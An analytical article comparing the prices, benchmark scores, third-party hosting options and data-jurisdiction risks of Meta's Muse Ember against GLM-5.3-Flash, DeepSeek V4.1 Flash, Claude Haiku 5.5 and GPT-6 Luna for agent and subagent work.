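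DeepSeek's peak prices account for a factor of about two in the cost difference for the 75-turn session, and the number of tokens must account for the other factor of two, though the exact split depends on the mix of token types. At peak, DeepSeek charges 1.5 times as much as Ember for cached input, 2.4 times as much for output and three times as much for fresh input. At Ember's rates, the tokens in DeepSeek's $0.60 session would have cost between $0.20 and $0.40, or 1.5 to 2.9 times as much as the tokens Ember used. Had the $0.60 been an off-peak cost, the multiple would have been at least 2.9.

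The token counts here come from older versions of the index. The September version of V4.1 Flash averaged 89,000 output tokens per task at max effort, including 63,000 reasoning tokens, according to Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.5, which scored one point less at high effort, used 27,000. At DeepSeek's price of $1.20 per million output tokens, output accounted for almost 11 of the 27 cents that V4.1 Flash cost per task, and input accounted for the other 16.

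If DeepSeek's bill splits in the same proportions in version 5 of the index, DeepSeek's tokens would cost 22 to 34 cents at Ember's prices, or 1.6 to 2.5 times what Ember's own tokens cost. Peak pricing would then account for a factor of roughly two in the fourfold gap, and DeepSeek's heavier token use for the rest. Off-peak, DeepSeek's prices are so close to Ember's that nearly all of the remaining gap comes from token use.

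DeepSeek's October revision, 1017, generated 210 million tokens on the same set of tests, compared with 253 million for the September version. Artificial Analysis still calls it "very verbose", since the median for comparable open models was 140 million. The cost per task fell only from $0.27 to $0.26 because output was the smaller part of the cost.

These results change the earlier estimates, which had DeepSeek's model costing only slightly more than Ember for a coding session. If it uses twice as many tokens, an off-peak session would cost about 45 cents instead of 23, compared with 19 for Ember. The effect on the long-document job should be smaller, because most of its tokens come from files the developer supplies, whose length doesn't depend on how verbose the model is.

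### Why Haiku costs three times as much

Haiku has the same headline prices as Ember but costs three times as much per task at max effort. According to Artificial Analysis, this is because Ember's cached input is 60% cheaper and Ember generates about a third as many output tokens.

Both matter, but together they may not account for the whole difference. In the 75-turn session, charging two and a half times as much for cached input and tripling the output would multiply Ember's bill by 2.2. Haiku probably also used more input. Anthropic's charge for storing text in the cache and its higher rates above 100,000 tokens could also add to the gap, and an agent could reach that length well before the end of a hard task.

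Luna is much closer to Ember in cost, at $0.15 per task at max effort, but scores eight points lower. Replacing Luna with Ember would save a developer less than two cents per task, and the main gain would be the higher score.

### Why GLM's score fell from 57 to 28

In August, Artificial Analysis' page *GLM-5.3-Flash* gave the model a score of 57 and a cost of $0.09 per task. By November it scored 28 and cost $0.58 per task. Both calculations used the same Z.ai standard prices for fresh input and output, so the index had changed.

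The August result used version 4.1.1, which also had nine benchmarks, but none of them is in version 5 in the same form. Between September and October, Artificial Analysis removed or replaced seven of them in stages. It also revised the questions in AA-Omniscience and made its physics test harder by removing 30 of the 70 problems, which seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Changes like these lower every model's score. The highest score on version 5 at its launch was 58, so comparing GLM's August result directly with the new scores would misleadingly place a cheap, small model one point behind the top-scoring model.

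DeepSeek's revision 1017 provides a cleaner test, because Artificial Analysis measured the unchanged model on two versions of its evaluation within a few weeks. The model scored 45 at $0.26 per task on version 4.3.2. On version 5, it scored 32 in October and 33 in November, when it cost $0.60 per task, more than twice as much as on version 4.3.2. The one-point rise may reflect Artificial Analysis's regrading of the physics answers in November.

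GLM's cost per task rose more than sixfold, but the earlier figure comes from an older, easier version of the index. The newer version has more long agent tasks, which are especially expensive on a model with costly cached input. In August, GLM generated 150 million output tokens over the whole index, more than twice the median for models in its price range, so its low cost per task then did not come from short answers.

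Artificial Analysis reported that the best open-weight model trailed the overall leader by 3 points on version 4.3 of the index and by 12 on version 5. One possible reason is that 60% of the new version uses private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot train on. Another is that version 5 gives more weight to scientific agent tasks, where open models did badly. Those tasks would matter little to a developer who wants a model to sort contracts.

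Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model architectures, stores scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields for this reason. He warns that a difference between versions may come from the tests as well as from the models. The same applies to costs, since Ember's $0.14 comes from much longer tasks than GLM's old $0.09.

### How far the results can be trusted

The cache rate could change these costs more than any other assumption. If a tenth of the cached input in the 75-turn session missed the cache, Ember's cost would rise from 6.8 to 14 cents and GLM's from 27 to 36 cents. GLM would then cost 2.6 times as much as Ember, down from 4.0 times. Artificial Analysis published Ember's result on the day Meta released the model, so whatever cache rate it used came before Meta's service had to store text for a large number of paying customers.

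Meta triples Ember's rates for requests above 200,000 tokens, which some of the longer tests could easily produce. Artificial Analysis lists only the lower rates. If its calculation also leaves out the tripled rates, $0.14 is too low.

Meta also labelled Ember's costs "estimates at proposed pricing" above its chart, but described them as costs at list pricing in a note below it. The two descriptions are consistent if Meta later adopted the prices it had proposed. It seems to have done so, since its figures round to the same $0.14 and $0.12 that Artificial Analysis published alongside the final prices. But the label above the chart indicates that Meta calculated the costs before the launch.

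The comparison with DeepSeek covers only max effort and the agent programs the evaluator chose. Developers often run subagents at lower effort, which may remove much of the extra cost of a model that reasons at length. A different agent program could also change the result, for instance by summarising the history before it grows long. That would reduce GLM's cost the most, because repeated text costs the most with GLM.

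Language models grade several of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Luna, one of the competitors, judges FrontierCode. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge the written work in AA-Briefcase, where Artificial Analysis uses panels of three to reduce any preference for a judge's own family. No judge in the index comes from Meta, DeepSeek or Z.ai, so any remaining bias would more likely favour Haiku and Luna over Ember than Ember over the Chinese models.

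Artificial Analysis also has commercial interests in the industry it measures. It sells data and other products, and the day after Ember's release it launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells competing models and offers Ember through Google Cloud. Artificial Analysis published its Ember results on the day of the release, so Meta must have given it access beforehand. The article on Ember does not say whether Meta paid for the testing. Early access did not necessarily influence the scores, but Meta chose which ones to put in its launch charts.

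## How well the models do the work

Ember at max effort scores slightly above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and well above GLM-5.3-Flash on the Intelligence Index, but its results vary a lot between kinds of work. Its published test results, weighted as they are in the index, give it about half of the available points for office work and a third for coding. It averages about 26% on the scientific agent tasks, physics problems and difficult academic questions, which together make up 35% of the index.

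Artificial Analysis ran all nine benchmarks on the Chinese models too, but its article on Ember gives only their overall scores, which are a poor guide to subagent work. A 20-point difference on the scientific agent tasks would produce the three-point gap between Ember and DeepSeek's model, even if the two scored the same on everything else. GLM trails Ember by eight points. Even on one of the most heavily weighted tests, it would take a 53-point difference to produce that gap, so GLM is probably weaker at several kinds of work.

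The table shows the tests for which Meta or Artificial Analysis published a comparison of Ember with Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, all at max effort. Neither announcement has a directly comparable figure for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3-Flash for any of these tests.

| Test | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA, strict scoring | 37.8% | 13.9% | 20.2% |
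| Terminal-Bench 4.0, same agent program | 40.9% | 32.8% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, best published result | 40.9% | 39.2% | 16.4% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 27.2% | 34.9% | 25.2% |
| Coding Agent Index | 46 | 37 | 31 |
| GDP.pdf | 22.8% | 20.8% | 22.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | 1521 | 1574 | – |
| OSWorld 2.1, finished tasks only | 33.8% | 27.8% | 17.0% |
| OSWorld 2.1, with partial credit | 69.5% | 68.9% | 50.5% |
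| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 21.1% | 34.7% | – |

### Business automation

Zapier, a company that connects office programs, built AutomationBench, which runs workflows in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Salesforce and Slack. *Introducing AutomationBench* lists the difficulties Zapier built in, including contacts with similar names, inconsistent formats and chains of steps in which one wrong call spoils the later ones. The model also has to find out which requests each program accepts.

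Meta reports 37.8% for Ember on this test, and Artificial Analysis, which uses a different scoring rule, reports 68.1%. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides Zapier's checks into objectives, which the model must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. A task scores zero if the model breaks any guardrail, and otherwise scores the share of objectives the model completed. EconoTimes describes Meta's figure as "strict pass@1". Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model passes on its first attempt, and "strict" almost certainly means that the model must complete every objective and break no guardrail to pass.

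A task might have four objectives, such as changing a customer's address in two programs, telling the account manager and logging the change. A model that completes three of them and damages nothing scores 75% under Artificial Analysis' rule and 0% under the strict one. If it completes all four but also changes the address of another customer with a similar name, it scores 0% under both.

The two figures are compatible. If they come from the same runs, Ember fully completed 38% of the tasks and averaged about half credit on the rest. The strict figure is the better guide for a company that lets the agent work unattended, because someone has to find and finish every incomplete workflow. Failures also add to the cost. If each attempt cost the same on all three models, then by the strict figure a finished workflow would cost almost twice as much on Luna as on Ember, and 2.7 times as much on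 Haiku.

Under the more lenient rule, Ember is level with OpenAI's large GPT-6 Astra and with Muse Wonder, which costs forty times as much per token. This is Ember's best result, and it is in the kind of work Meta advertises the model for. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at xhigh effort, has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, at 79.3%. Neon completes 94% of the objectives, so it loses most of its points by breaking guardrails.

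Across the models Artificial Analysis tested in July, agents completed about a third of the objectives in finance tasks and about 60% in support and operations. Ember will therefore probably do worse in an accounts department than its average suggests.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 27.8% on the test in July, the highest of any open-weight model, but it broke guardrails considerably more often than the leading models. This result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3-Flash, which is a later model of a different size. The top score on the test has risen by 31 points since July.

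### Coding

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line jobs, ranging from administering a system to training a small model. An attempt succeeds only if the result passes every test. Artificial Analysis runs each job three times, for a total of 198 attempts. Ember succeeded in 81 of them (40.9%) and Haiku in 65.

Meta's table lists Haiku at 39.2% because it uses each model's best published result with any agent program. Ember's figure is the same in both places, so this choice helps Meta's competitor. It cuts Ember's lead from eight points to less than two, or about one job out of 66, which is too small to mean much.

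The agent program, which developers call a harness, can affect a score because it controls which tools the model has, how much of a long output the model receives, and when to stop a slow command. For Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis uses a simple program, mini-swe-agent, that gives the model little more than a command line. In the version for scientific tasks, each command has 30 seconds to finish, so a model that doesn't run a long calculation in the background loses the result. A program written for one model can compensate for such habits.

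The choice of agent program can change a model's score by much more than the differences between these small models. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares three results for the August version of DeepSeek's larger model on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1. The headline result was 87.9%. Artificial Analysis measured 78.7% with a different agent program, and the evaluator Vals AI measured 54.7% with its own.

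One reason to be careful with the developers' figures for the Chinese models is that some come from different versions of a test. Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results*, a set of numbers that a user took from Z.ai's chart, gives GLM-5.3-Flash 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Ember's 40.9% is from version 4.0, which has different and harder tasks, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The page also gives GLM 63.4% on DeepSWE, a test of difficult software repairs, and 55.3% on Humanity's Last Exam. Meta's table includes neither test, and the Intelligence Index now uses a revised version of the exam.

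The headline of Franzen's September article says DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both much more expensive models, on benchmarks. The article's summary is more cautious, saying that early third-party evidence pointed to good performance for the price "rather than a clean intelligence lead".

Haiku scores higher than Ember on FrontierCode 2.0, reversing their earlier order. Haiku averages 34.9% and Ember 27.2%, only two points more than Luna. The benchmark is meant to measure whether the maintainers of open-source programs would accept a model's changes. A change scores zero if it fails any essential check or if the model looked up the solution. Other changes earn a weighted score for quality.

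The two tests suggest that Ember is good at getting a program to work but less good at writing code that a maintainer would want to keep. That weakness may not matter for a subagent that diagnoses failing tests or runs a series of commands. If its changes go into a product, however, a programmer has to review and correct them, and a few minutes of the programmer's time cost more than thousands of Ember calls.

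### Results in the developers' own coding tools

In the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis tests each model in its developer's own tool. Ember scores 46 in Meta's Muse Code, Haiku scores 37 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Luna scores 31 in OpenAI's Codex. Ember's lead comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of questions about existing code. Ember trails Haiku on FrontierCode.

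These scores are for a model and a tool together, so they are most useful to someone who would install both. *Meta Muse Code review* (Kira, 2026), written in August for the software company eesel, calls the tool "a very good harness wrapped around an average model". The model at the time was Muse Spark 1.2. Kira also objected that Meta had compared Spark 1.2 in Muse Code with Spark 1.1 in a generic agent program, which makes it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

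The same doubt applies less strongly to Ember's 46. Ember also beats Haiku on Terminal-Bench when both run in mini-swe-agent, so Muse Code cannot be the only reason for its lead. But a developer who calls Ember from another coding tool may not get a nine-point advantage over Haiku.

### Documents and computer use

Meta names reading long documents as one of Ember's jobs, but the evidence that it does this well is modest. The documents in GDP.pdf average 46 pages, and Artificial Analysis asks the model each of the 100 questions five times. Ember gave fully correct answers in 114 of the 500 attempts, the same number as Luna, while Haiku did so in 104.

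The scoring makes all three models look worse than they may be in practice. Each question has about 13 criteria, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass only about a quarter of the time. Extracting one date from a contract is closer to meeting a single criterion, but summarising the contract for a lawyer involves many, so a subagent will probably leave something out of most summaries.

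AA-Briefcase is a harder test of office work, in which the model has to work from a project's spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts. Artificial Analysis turns its judges' verdicts on the finished documents into an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Ember's rating is 53 points below Haiku's, a real but modest gap. A chess player with that lead would be expected to score about 58% of the points against the lower-rated player.

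Meta left this result out of its table. Ember is first or tied for first in nine of the table's ten rows, all except FrontierCode. The table also omits AA-Briefcase and the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience, the two other tests on which Artificial Analysis found Ember behind Haiku.

OSWorld 2.1 tests whether a model can operate ordinary desktop programs. Ember and Haiku score less than a point apart with partial credit, but Ember finishes 33.8% of the tasks, compared with 27.8% for Haiku and 17.0% for Luna. Even Ember leaves about two-thirds of the tasks unfinished, which is too many for unsupervised use.

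Meta also reports that Ember leads on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complete agent tasks, with 61.6 against about 57 for each competitor. On PerceptionBench, a test of recognizing fine visual detail, Ember scores 80.6, two points more than Haiku. Apart from AutomationBench, its widest lead over Haiku is on the "Personal Superintelligence Index", at 46.8 against 36.1, but that is an internal Meta benchmark. No row in the table tests audio or video, the two kinds of input that Ember officially accepts and the Chinese models don't.

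### Knowledge and declining to answer

AA-Omniscience tests how well models answer factual questions from memory in subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Ember gets 21.1% right and declines to answer 64%. Its accuracy is the lowest among the models of similar overall ability that Artificial Analysis compared. Haiku gets 34.7% right and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gets 50.5%.

Its hallucination rate is 17.4%, half of Haiku's. This is easy to misread as the share of its answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains a high rate as meaning that when models don't know the answer, "they nearly always respond anyway". The calculation therefore leaves out the questions a model got right:

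hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

Ember's figures fit this formula. The model answered about 630 of the 3,000 questions correctly and declined 1,920. Of the roughly 2,370 it did not get right, 17.4% is about 410 wrong answers, which leaves a few dozen partial ones.

Ember's definite answers are wrong about 39% of the time, and Haiku's about 39 or 40%. Ember gives fewer wrong answers than Haiku only because it answers fewer questions.

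How useful that caution is depends on what the agent does next. In the earlier example of forty supplier contracts, a blank where the renewal date should be prompts the planning model to look again, while a wrong date goes into the summary and probably nobody notices. Declining to answer also works well if the agent can search the web, since the refusal can trigger a search.

Declining does harm when the subagent has to supply facts itself, such as how a programming library behaves or which of two tax rules is in force. A developer could pass every declined request on to Muse Wonder. If Ember declined as often as in the test and both models used the same number of tokens, this would cost two thirds as much as sending every request to Wonder, so most of the saving from using Ember would disappear. Declining is also a problem in routing, because a request the router declines to route must go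 to a default model, which is usually the expensive one.

The test provides little evidence about extraction, where the answer is in the text the model receives. Ember might be just as likely to withhold an answer there and leave fields blank that it could have filled in. A developer can check this with a few hundred documents whose contents are already known.

DeepSeek's models before V4.1 Flash showed the opposite tendency. The first V4 Flash, released in April, had a hallucination rate of 96%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 84% for the July revision, with no improvement in accuracy. Those figures come from an older set of questions, so they cannot be compared directly with Ember's 17.4%. If V4.1 Flash behaves the same way, a planning model would get far fewer warnings from it than from Ember and would have to check more of its answers.

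### Speed

TrustList reports that Artificial Analysis's page for Ember showed an average of 3.1 minutes per Intelligence Index task on 10 November. That average is for max effort and includes long agent tasks, so it is a poor guide to how long an extraction call takes. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis estimates time from the number of output tokens and the model's output speed. If it does the same for the whole index, the 3.1 minutes exclude the time tools take to run.

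Token use gives a rough idea of how long the others take. Ember writes about a third as many output tokens as Haiku at max effort, so it would finish in about a third of the time if both generated tokens at the same speed. DeepSeek's model also writes more tokens than Ember, but its developer could make up for that with faster hardware, and there is no like-for-like timing.

Artificial Analysis measures both the time to a model's first token, which may be part of its reasoning, and the time to the first token of its answer. For a short call, such as a router returning a single word, the second figure is almost the entire delay. GLM always reasons before it answers, but DeepSeek's model can skip that step, so it may be quicker for routing even though it writes more on hard tasks.

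### What Meta's partners reported

Meta's announcement quotes five companies that tried Ember before its release. The most specific quote is from Box, which stores and manages companies' documents. Yashodha Bhavnani, its vice president of AI products, says Ember can score a contract clause by clause against a company's negotiation rules and "land on the right overall risk rating", and can screen job candidates and flag borderline ones. Both are realistic subagent jobs. Box's statement shows that Ember can do these tasks, but Box used its own test and gave no score, error rate or comparison with another model, so readers can't tell how often Ember gets them right.

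Even less evidence supports the praise from Cline's founder for Ember's coding and document analysis. Artificial Analysis' results only partly support his view, since Ember scores below Haiku on FrontierCode and level with Luna on GDP.pdf.

Dane Knecht, the chief technology officer of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said Ember was "up to 30% faster at the tail" than a comparable model, according to EconoTimes. The tail means the slowest requests, often the slowest 1%. These matter more to agents than to people asking single questions. If one call in a hundred is slow, an agent that has to wait for forty subagents will run into at least one slow call about a third of the time.

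Knecht did not name the other model or say how he defined the tail, and "up to" means 30% was the best case. Cloudflare also ran its tests before the launch, when Ember had few users. The slowest requests usually slow down the most when a service gets busy, so the figure may not have lasted.

All five companies had early access, and Meta chose which of their comments to print. The comments may still be true, but they are much weaker evidence than a test with published rules. The missing comparison with the Chinese models would be cheap to run, at least for extraction. At list prices and with the token counts assumed earlier, running a thousand documents through Ember, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash off-peak would cost about $1.12 in total. Preparing a thousand correct answers to check the results against would cost far more.

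## What open weights add: other hosts and own hardware

Meta controls who may sell Ember, but anyone with enough hardware can sell GLM-5.3-Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and dozens of companies do. The open models can therefore be bought for less than Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own list prices. For the extraction job priced earlier, the cheapest host would charge less than a third of what Ember costs. But a cheap host may be slow, return frequent errors or serve a less accurate copy of the model.

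### Hosts and their prices

ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) counted 35 hosts for GLM on 12 October, with fresh input from $0.032 per million tokens. In late November, OpenRouter's page for the model, *Z.ai*, showed 34 hosts charging between $0.0356 and $0.225. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* showed 25 hosts for DeepSeek's model around the start of December, with fresh input from $0.051 to $0.45.

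Hosts other than the developers did not pay to train these models, so they can cut their prices until they barely cover the cost of machines and electricity. A host with idle machines may temporarily charge even less to earn some income from them. Several hosts were advertising discounts of 20% to 50%.

The host with the lowest input price may still be a poor choice for an agent. In October that host was OpenInference, which charged $0.032 for both new and cached input, so customers saved nothing on repeated text. It charged $1.20 for output. The coding session from the price comparison would have cost 58 cents there and 48 cents at Z.ai.

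The table applies newer prices to that session and to the million extraction calls. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

| Offer | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Million extraction calls | Coding session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 | $300 | $0.19 |
| GLM, Z.ai's own service | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $400 | $0.48 |
| GLM, host with the cheapest fresh input | $0.0356 | $0.03 | $0.0815 | $88 | $0.33 |
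| GLM, host with the cheapest cached input | $0.0375 | $0.0075 | $0.125 | $100 | $0.12 |
| GLM, host with the most expensive cached input | $0.065 | $0.064 | $0.24 | $178 | $0.72 |
| DeepSeek, own service, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $420 | $0.23 |
| DeepSeek, host with the cheapest fresh input | $0.051 | $0.018 | $0.567 | $215 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek, cheapest host for the coding session | $0.12 | $0.0024 | $0.48 | $336 | $0.18 |

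Extraction was Ember's best case at list prices, but both open models are cheaper for it at other hosts. GLM reasons before every answer, which adds output, but at the cheapest host it could write about 2,600 extra tokens per call before the job cost as much as on Ember. For work that can wait, OpenRouter lists batch prices for GLM from $0.024 for input and $0.069 for output. At those prices the job would cost $62, compared with $150 on Claude Haiku 5.5 through Anthropic's Batch API.

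Ember is much more competitive on price for the coding session. Only two of the 40 standard offers for GLM on OpenRouter would cost less than Ember's 19 cents, and only one offer for DeepSeek's model would be cheaper, by one cent.

A cheaply hosted DeepSeek or GLM model looks like a better substitute for Ember in routine tool calls than in long documents, judging by the Artificial Analysis scores reproduced on OpenRouter's pages. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, the September version of DeepSeek's model scored 68.9%, about the same as Ember's 68.1%, and GLM scored 60.4%. On GDP.pdf, which tests work with long documents, Ember scored 22.8%, GLM 15.4% and DeepSeek's model 12.8%. Turning off reasoning to save money on DeepSeek's model lowers its AutomationBench-AA score to 47.8%.

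### What a low price can hide

Speed is the most obvious drawback. The GLM host that would run the coding session for 12 cents generates 18 tokens per second, so the session's 200,000 output tokens would take about three hours. A host that generates 170 tokens per second would need about 20 minutes. Z.ai's own service is also slow. *GLM-5.3-Flash* now lists 42.7 minutes per Intelligence Index task at 52 tokens per second, compared with 3.1 minutes for Ember. A faster host could cut GLM's time to perhaps a quarter or a third of that, but GLM would still be much slower than Ember.

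Cache performance affects the bill more, but it isn't on the price list. OpenRouter publishes the share of input that each host finds in its cache. Two GLM hosts, each with a substantial share of the traffic, both charge $0.15 per million tokens for fresh input and $0.03 for cached input. One found 89.7% of its input in the cache, and its customers paid an average of 4.2 cents per million input tokens. The other found 10.8%, and its customers paid an average of 13.7 cents. Some of that difference may come from the customers, since short, unrelated requests contain nothing that can be reused from the cache. Still, a developer should check the hit rate on a real workload before choosing a host for an agent.

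A host can also save money by reducing numerical precision, the number of bits it uses to store each model weight. The fp8 format uses eight bits, which allow at most 256 values, and fp4 uses four, which allow 16. Groups of weights share a scaling factor, which reduces the rounding error. Going from fp8 to fp4 halves the memory the weights need, so the same machine can serve more customers, but it may reduce accuracy.

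Z.ai publishes GLM in fp8, so a host that offers it in fp4 has reduced its precision. An fp4 label doesn't necessarily mean the same for DeepSeek's model, because DeepSeek's published weights already store most of the network in a four-bit format. Price is a poor guide to precision. In October, CoreWeave and Crusoe charged Z.ai's full rates for fresh input and output on four-bit versions of GLM, while StreamLake sold an fp8 version at $0.06 for fresh input, $0.012 for cached input and $0.20 for output. At StreamLake's rates, the coding session costs 19 cents, the same as with Ember. Several hosts did not state their precision.

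Some hosts shorten the context window. In October, Reka offered GLM with 262,000 tokens, a quarter of the full length and too short for the long-document job. Other hosts fail too many requests. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 endpoints (services through which a host offers a model) for the September version. Nine failed no requests, but the two worst failed 8.8% and 10.8%. At the higher rate, an agent making 150 requests would have to repeat about 16. The wait for the first token ranged from 6 seconds to more than 3 minutes.

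### Testing whether hosts serve the same model

Artificial Analysis's Endpoint Accuracy Index measures how much of a model's ability survives at each host. It runs the published weights on its own machines at the highest recommended precision, gives the same tests to every endpoint, and expresses each result as a percentage of its own. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three tests with equal weight:

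| Test | What it covers | Questions | Repeats | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-500 | Calling tools correctly | 500 | 3 | Badly parsed or formatted tool calls |
| HLE-250 | Hard academic questions | 250 | 10 | Short output limits, less reasoning, low precision |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 25 | Cut-off input, empty answers |

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) added GLM-5.3-Flash and the October revision of DeepSeek's model on 9 November. Across six open models, 24 of 103 endpoints fell below the reference, meaning that their whole 95% confidence interval lay under 100%. Chance alone would account for two or three of these, so the problem is real, but most endpoints passed. The test can miss small losses because the average interval is 4.3 points either way.

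The errors often have more ordinary causes than rounding. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in August, it found that the endpoints with the tightest output limits for GLM-5.2, a different, earlier model, scored half the reference or less on the academic questions. Those limits cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference. The lowest-scoring endpoints wrote about half as many tokens as the reference, so they would also have looked cheap per task. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

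The tool-call test is probably the most useful of the three for a subagent, because a host that garbles one call in twenty can make a long workflow fail even if its copy of the model reasons perfectly.

### Running the model on your own machines

Buyers of open models can also run them on their own hardware. They first need enough memory to hold all the parameters, since each token may need different experts. GLM's 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes at fp8, which uses one byte per parameter, and 160 at fp4. DeepSeek's 552 billion would take up 552 gigabytes at fp8 and 276 at fp4, and the published mixture of formats falls between the two.

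Artificial Analysis ran each model on four Nvidia GB200 chips with a combined memory of about 740 gigabytes. Loading GLM at fp8 leaves about 400 gigabytes for the software and the stored values behind cached input. Artificial Analysis still capped requests to DeepSeek's model at 458,752 tokens, less than half the full context window.

Whether such a machine pays for itself depends on rent, speed and how much of the time it is busy:

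cost per session = hourly rent ÷ (sessions per hour at full load × share of time busy)

Rents vary, but at an illustrative $5 per chip per hour, the machine costs $20 an hour, or $14,600 a month. Artificial Analysis's setup for DeepSeek's model allows up to 128 requests at once, and GLM's measured speed on Z.ai's service is 52 tokens per second per request. If the machine matched both figures, it would produce 24 million output tokens an hour, enough for 120 coding sessions.

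| Share of time busy | Sessions per month | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87,500 | $0.17 |
| 50% | 43,700 | $0.33 |
| 24% (a 40-hour week) | 20,800 | $0.70 |
| 10% | 8,700 | $1.67 |

On these assumptions, the machine is cheaper than Z.ai's price of 48 cents if it is busy at least 35% of the time. It is cheaper than Ember only if it is busy at least 88% of the time, day and night, and even at full load it saves only about two cents per session. It costs more than the cheapest GLM host at any load. Halving the rent would halve every cost in the table and lower the break-even point with Ember to 44%.

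The estimated speed is probably too high. Long histories take up memory, so the machine may have to handle fewer than 128 requests at once, and the estimate doesn't include the computing time needed to read half a million fresh tokens per session. The rent also doesn't cover a second machine for when the first one fails, or an engineer to keep the service running, who could easily cost as much as the machine. Hosts spread these costs over many customers, whose busy hours differ. Saving money is therefore a poor reason for most companies to run either model themselves.

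### Control over versions and data

A better reason to choose open weights is control over when the model changes. DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model on 10 September and, as Digital Matters notes, redirected the old name to V4.1 Flash. On 17 October DeepSeek replaced that version on its own service. A developer who had spent weeks testing prompts could have had the model change twice in under six weeks without changing any code. The September weights are still online and other hosts still serve them, so anyone who needs the older behaviour can keep it. If Meta withdraws a version of Ember, its customers can't keep using it.

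Developers can also fine-tune the open models, meaning train them further on their own examples. Training GLM on a few thousand correctly labelled contracts might make it better at one company's extraction work than a stronger general model. But hosts can charge low prices because they serve the same weights to everyone, so a customised model will often need its own machine, which the developer must then keep busy.

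Like any host, Meta spares customers the work of running machines. Ember's clearer advantage is audio input. Video input is a less certain advantage because Digital Matters and OpenRouter both list it for GLM, although Z.ai's model card lists only text and images.

Choosing a host also means choosing who receives the data an agent sends, which may include contracts, customer records and unpublished code. Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a foreign customer of DeepSeek or Z.ai would be unlikely to learn of a demand for its data and even less likely to contest it. European companies also need a legal basis for sending personal data to China. American companies, however, must comply with their own government's lawful demands too. Much agent work, such as using GLM to sort public web pages, also carries little risk because it involves nothing secret.

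There is hardly any financial reason to take the risk with DeepSeek's model. DeepInfra, an American host, charges $0.14 for fresh input and $0.42 for output on the September version. That is less than DeepSeek's off-peak price, and DeepInfra doesn't charge more at peak hours. Downloaded weights cannot send anything back to their developer, because they are only numbers that the host's software reads. Running the model on another host does not remove behavior it learned in training, such as slanted answers on Chinese politics, but this seldom matters for finding renewal dates.

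Stricter data guarantees can cost extra. In October the marketplace CheaperInference charged $0.08 for input and $0.28 for output on GLM, or $0.13 and $0.44 if the host kept no copy of the data. Vercel, a cloud company that also passes requests on to hosts, marks which hosts promise not to store the data they receive or train on it. For business customers, OpenRouter can keep GLM requests within Europe through one host, Inceptron, at $0.15 and $0.30. The extraction job would cost $360 at that price, a fifth more than on Ember. OpenRouter has no Europe-only option for DeepSeek's model.

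A developer who wants to avoid Chinese services also has to check who owns the host. StreamLake, which sold the cheap fp8 version of GLM in October, belongs to the Chinese video company Kuaishou. OpenRouter picks a host for each request unless the developer names or excludes some, so an agent left on the default setting could send its data to a company the developer doesn't know.

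## What the price shows about Meta's aims

Meta most likely took Ember's input and output prices from Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, then charged less for cached input to win agent work. Its executives describe a long effort to sell AI to businesses, in which a cheap model earns little itself but gives developers a reason to try the rest of Meta's range. Meta has not published what Ember costs to run. Prices at other companies suggest that Ember at least covers its running costs, but that depends on the model's size.

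### What Meta's executives have said

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the company could sell businesses access to its models, agents that talk to their customers, and perhaps computing capacity. Other companies were already offering to buy that capacity "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". For its agents, Meta expected to combine subscriptions, volume-based prices and fees that depend on results, as in its advertising business.

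In September Meta announced an Enterprise Platform and hired CJ Desai, the former head of the database company MongoDB, to build it. According to *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind* (Estrada, 2026), Li told analysts on 21 October that she hoped the business would become a "new diversified recurring revenue stream", with usage-based access to models as one part of it. She expected this to take several years and said Meta would increase its spending as customers showed demand.

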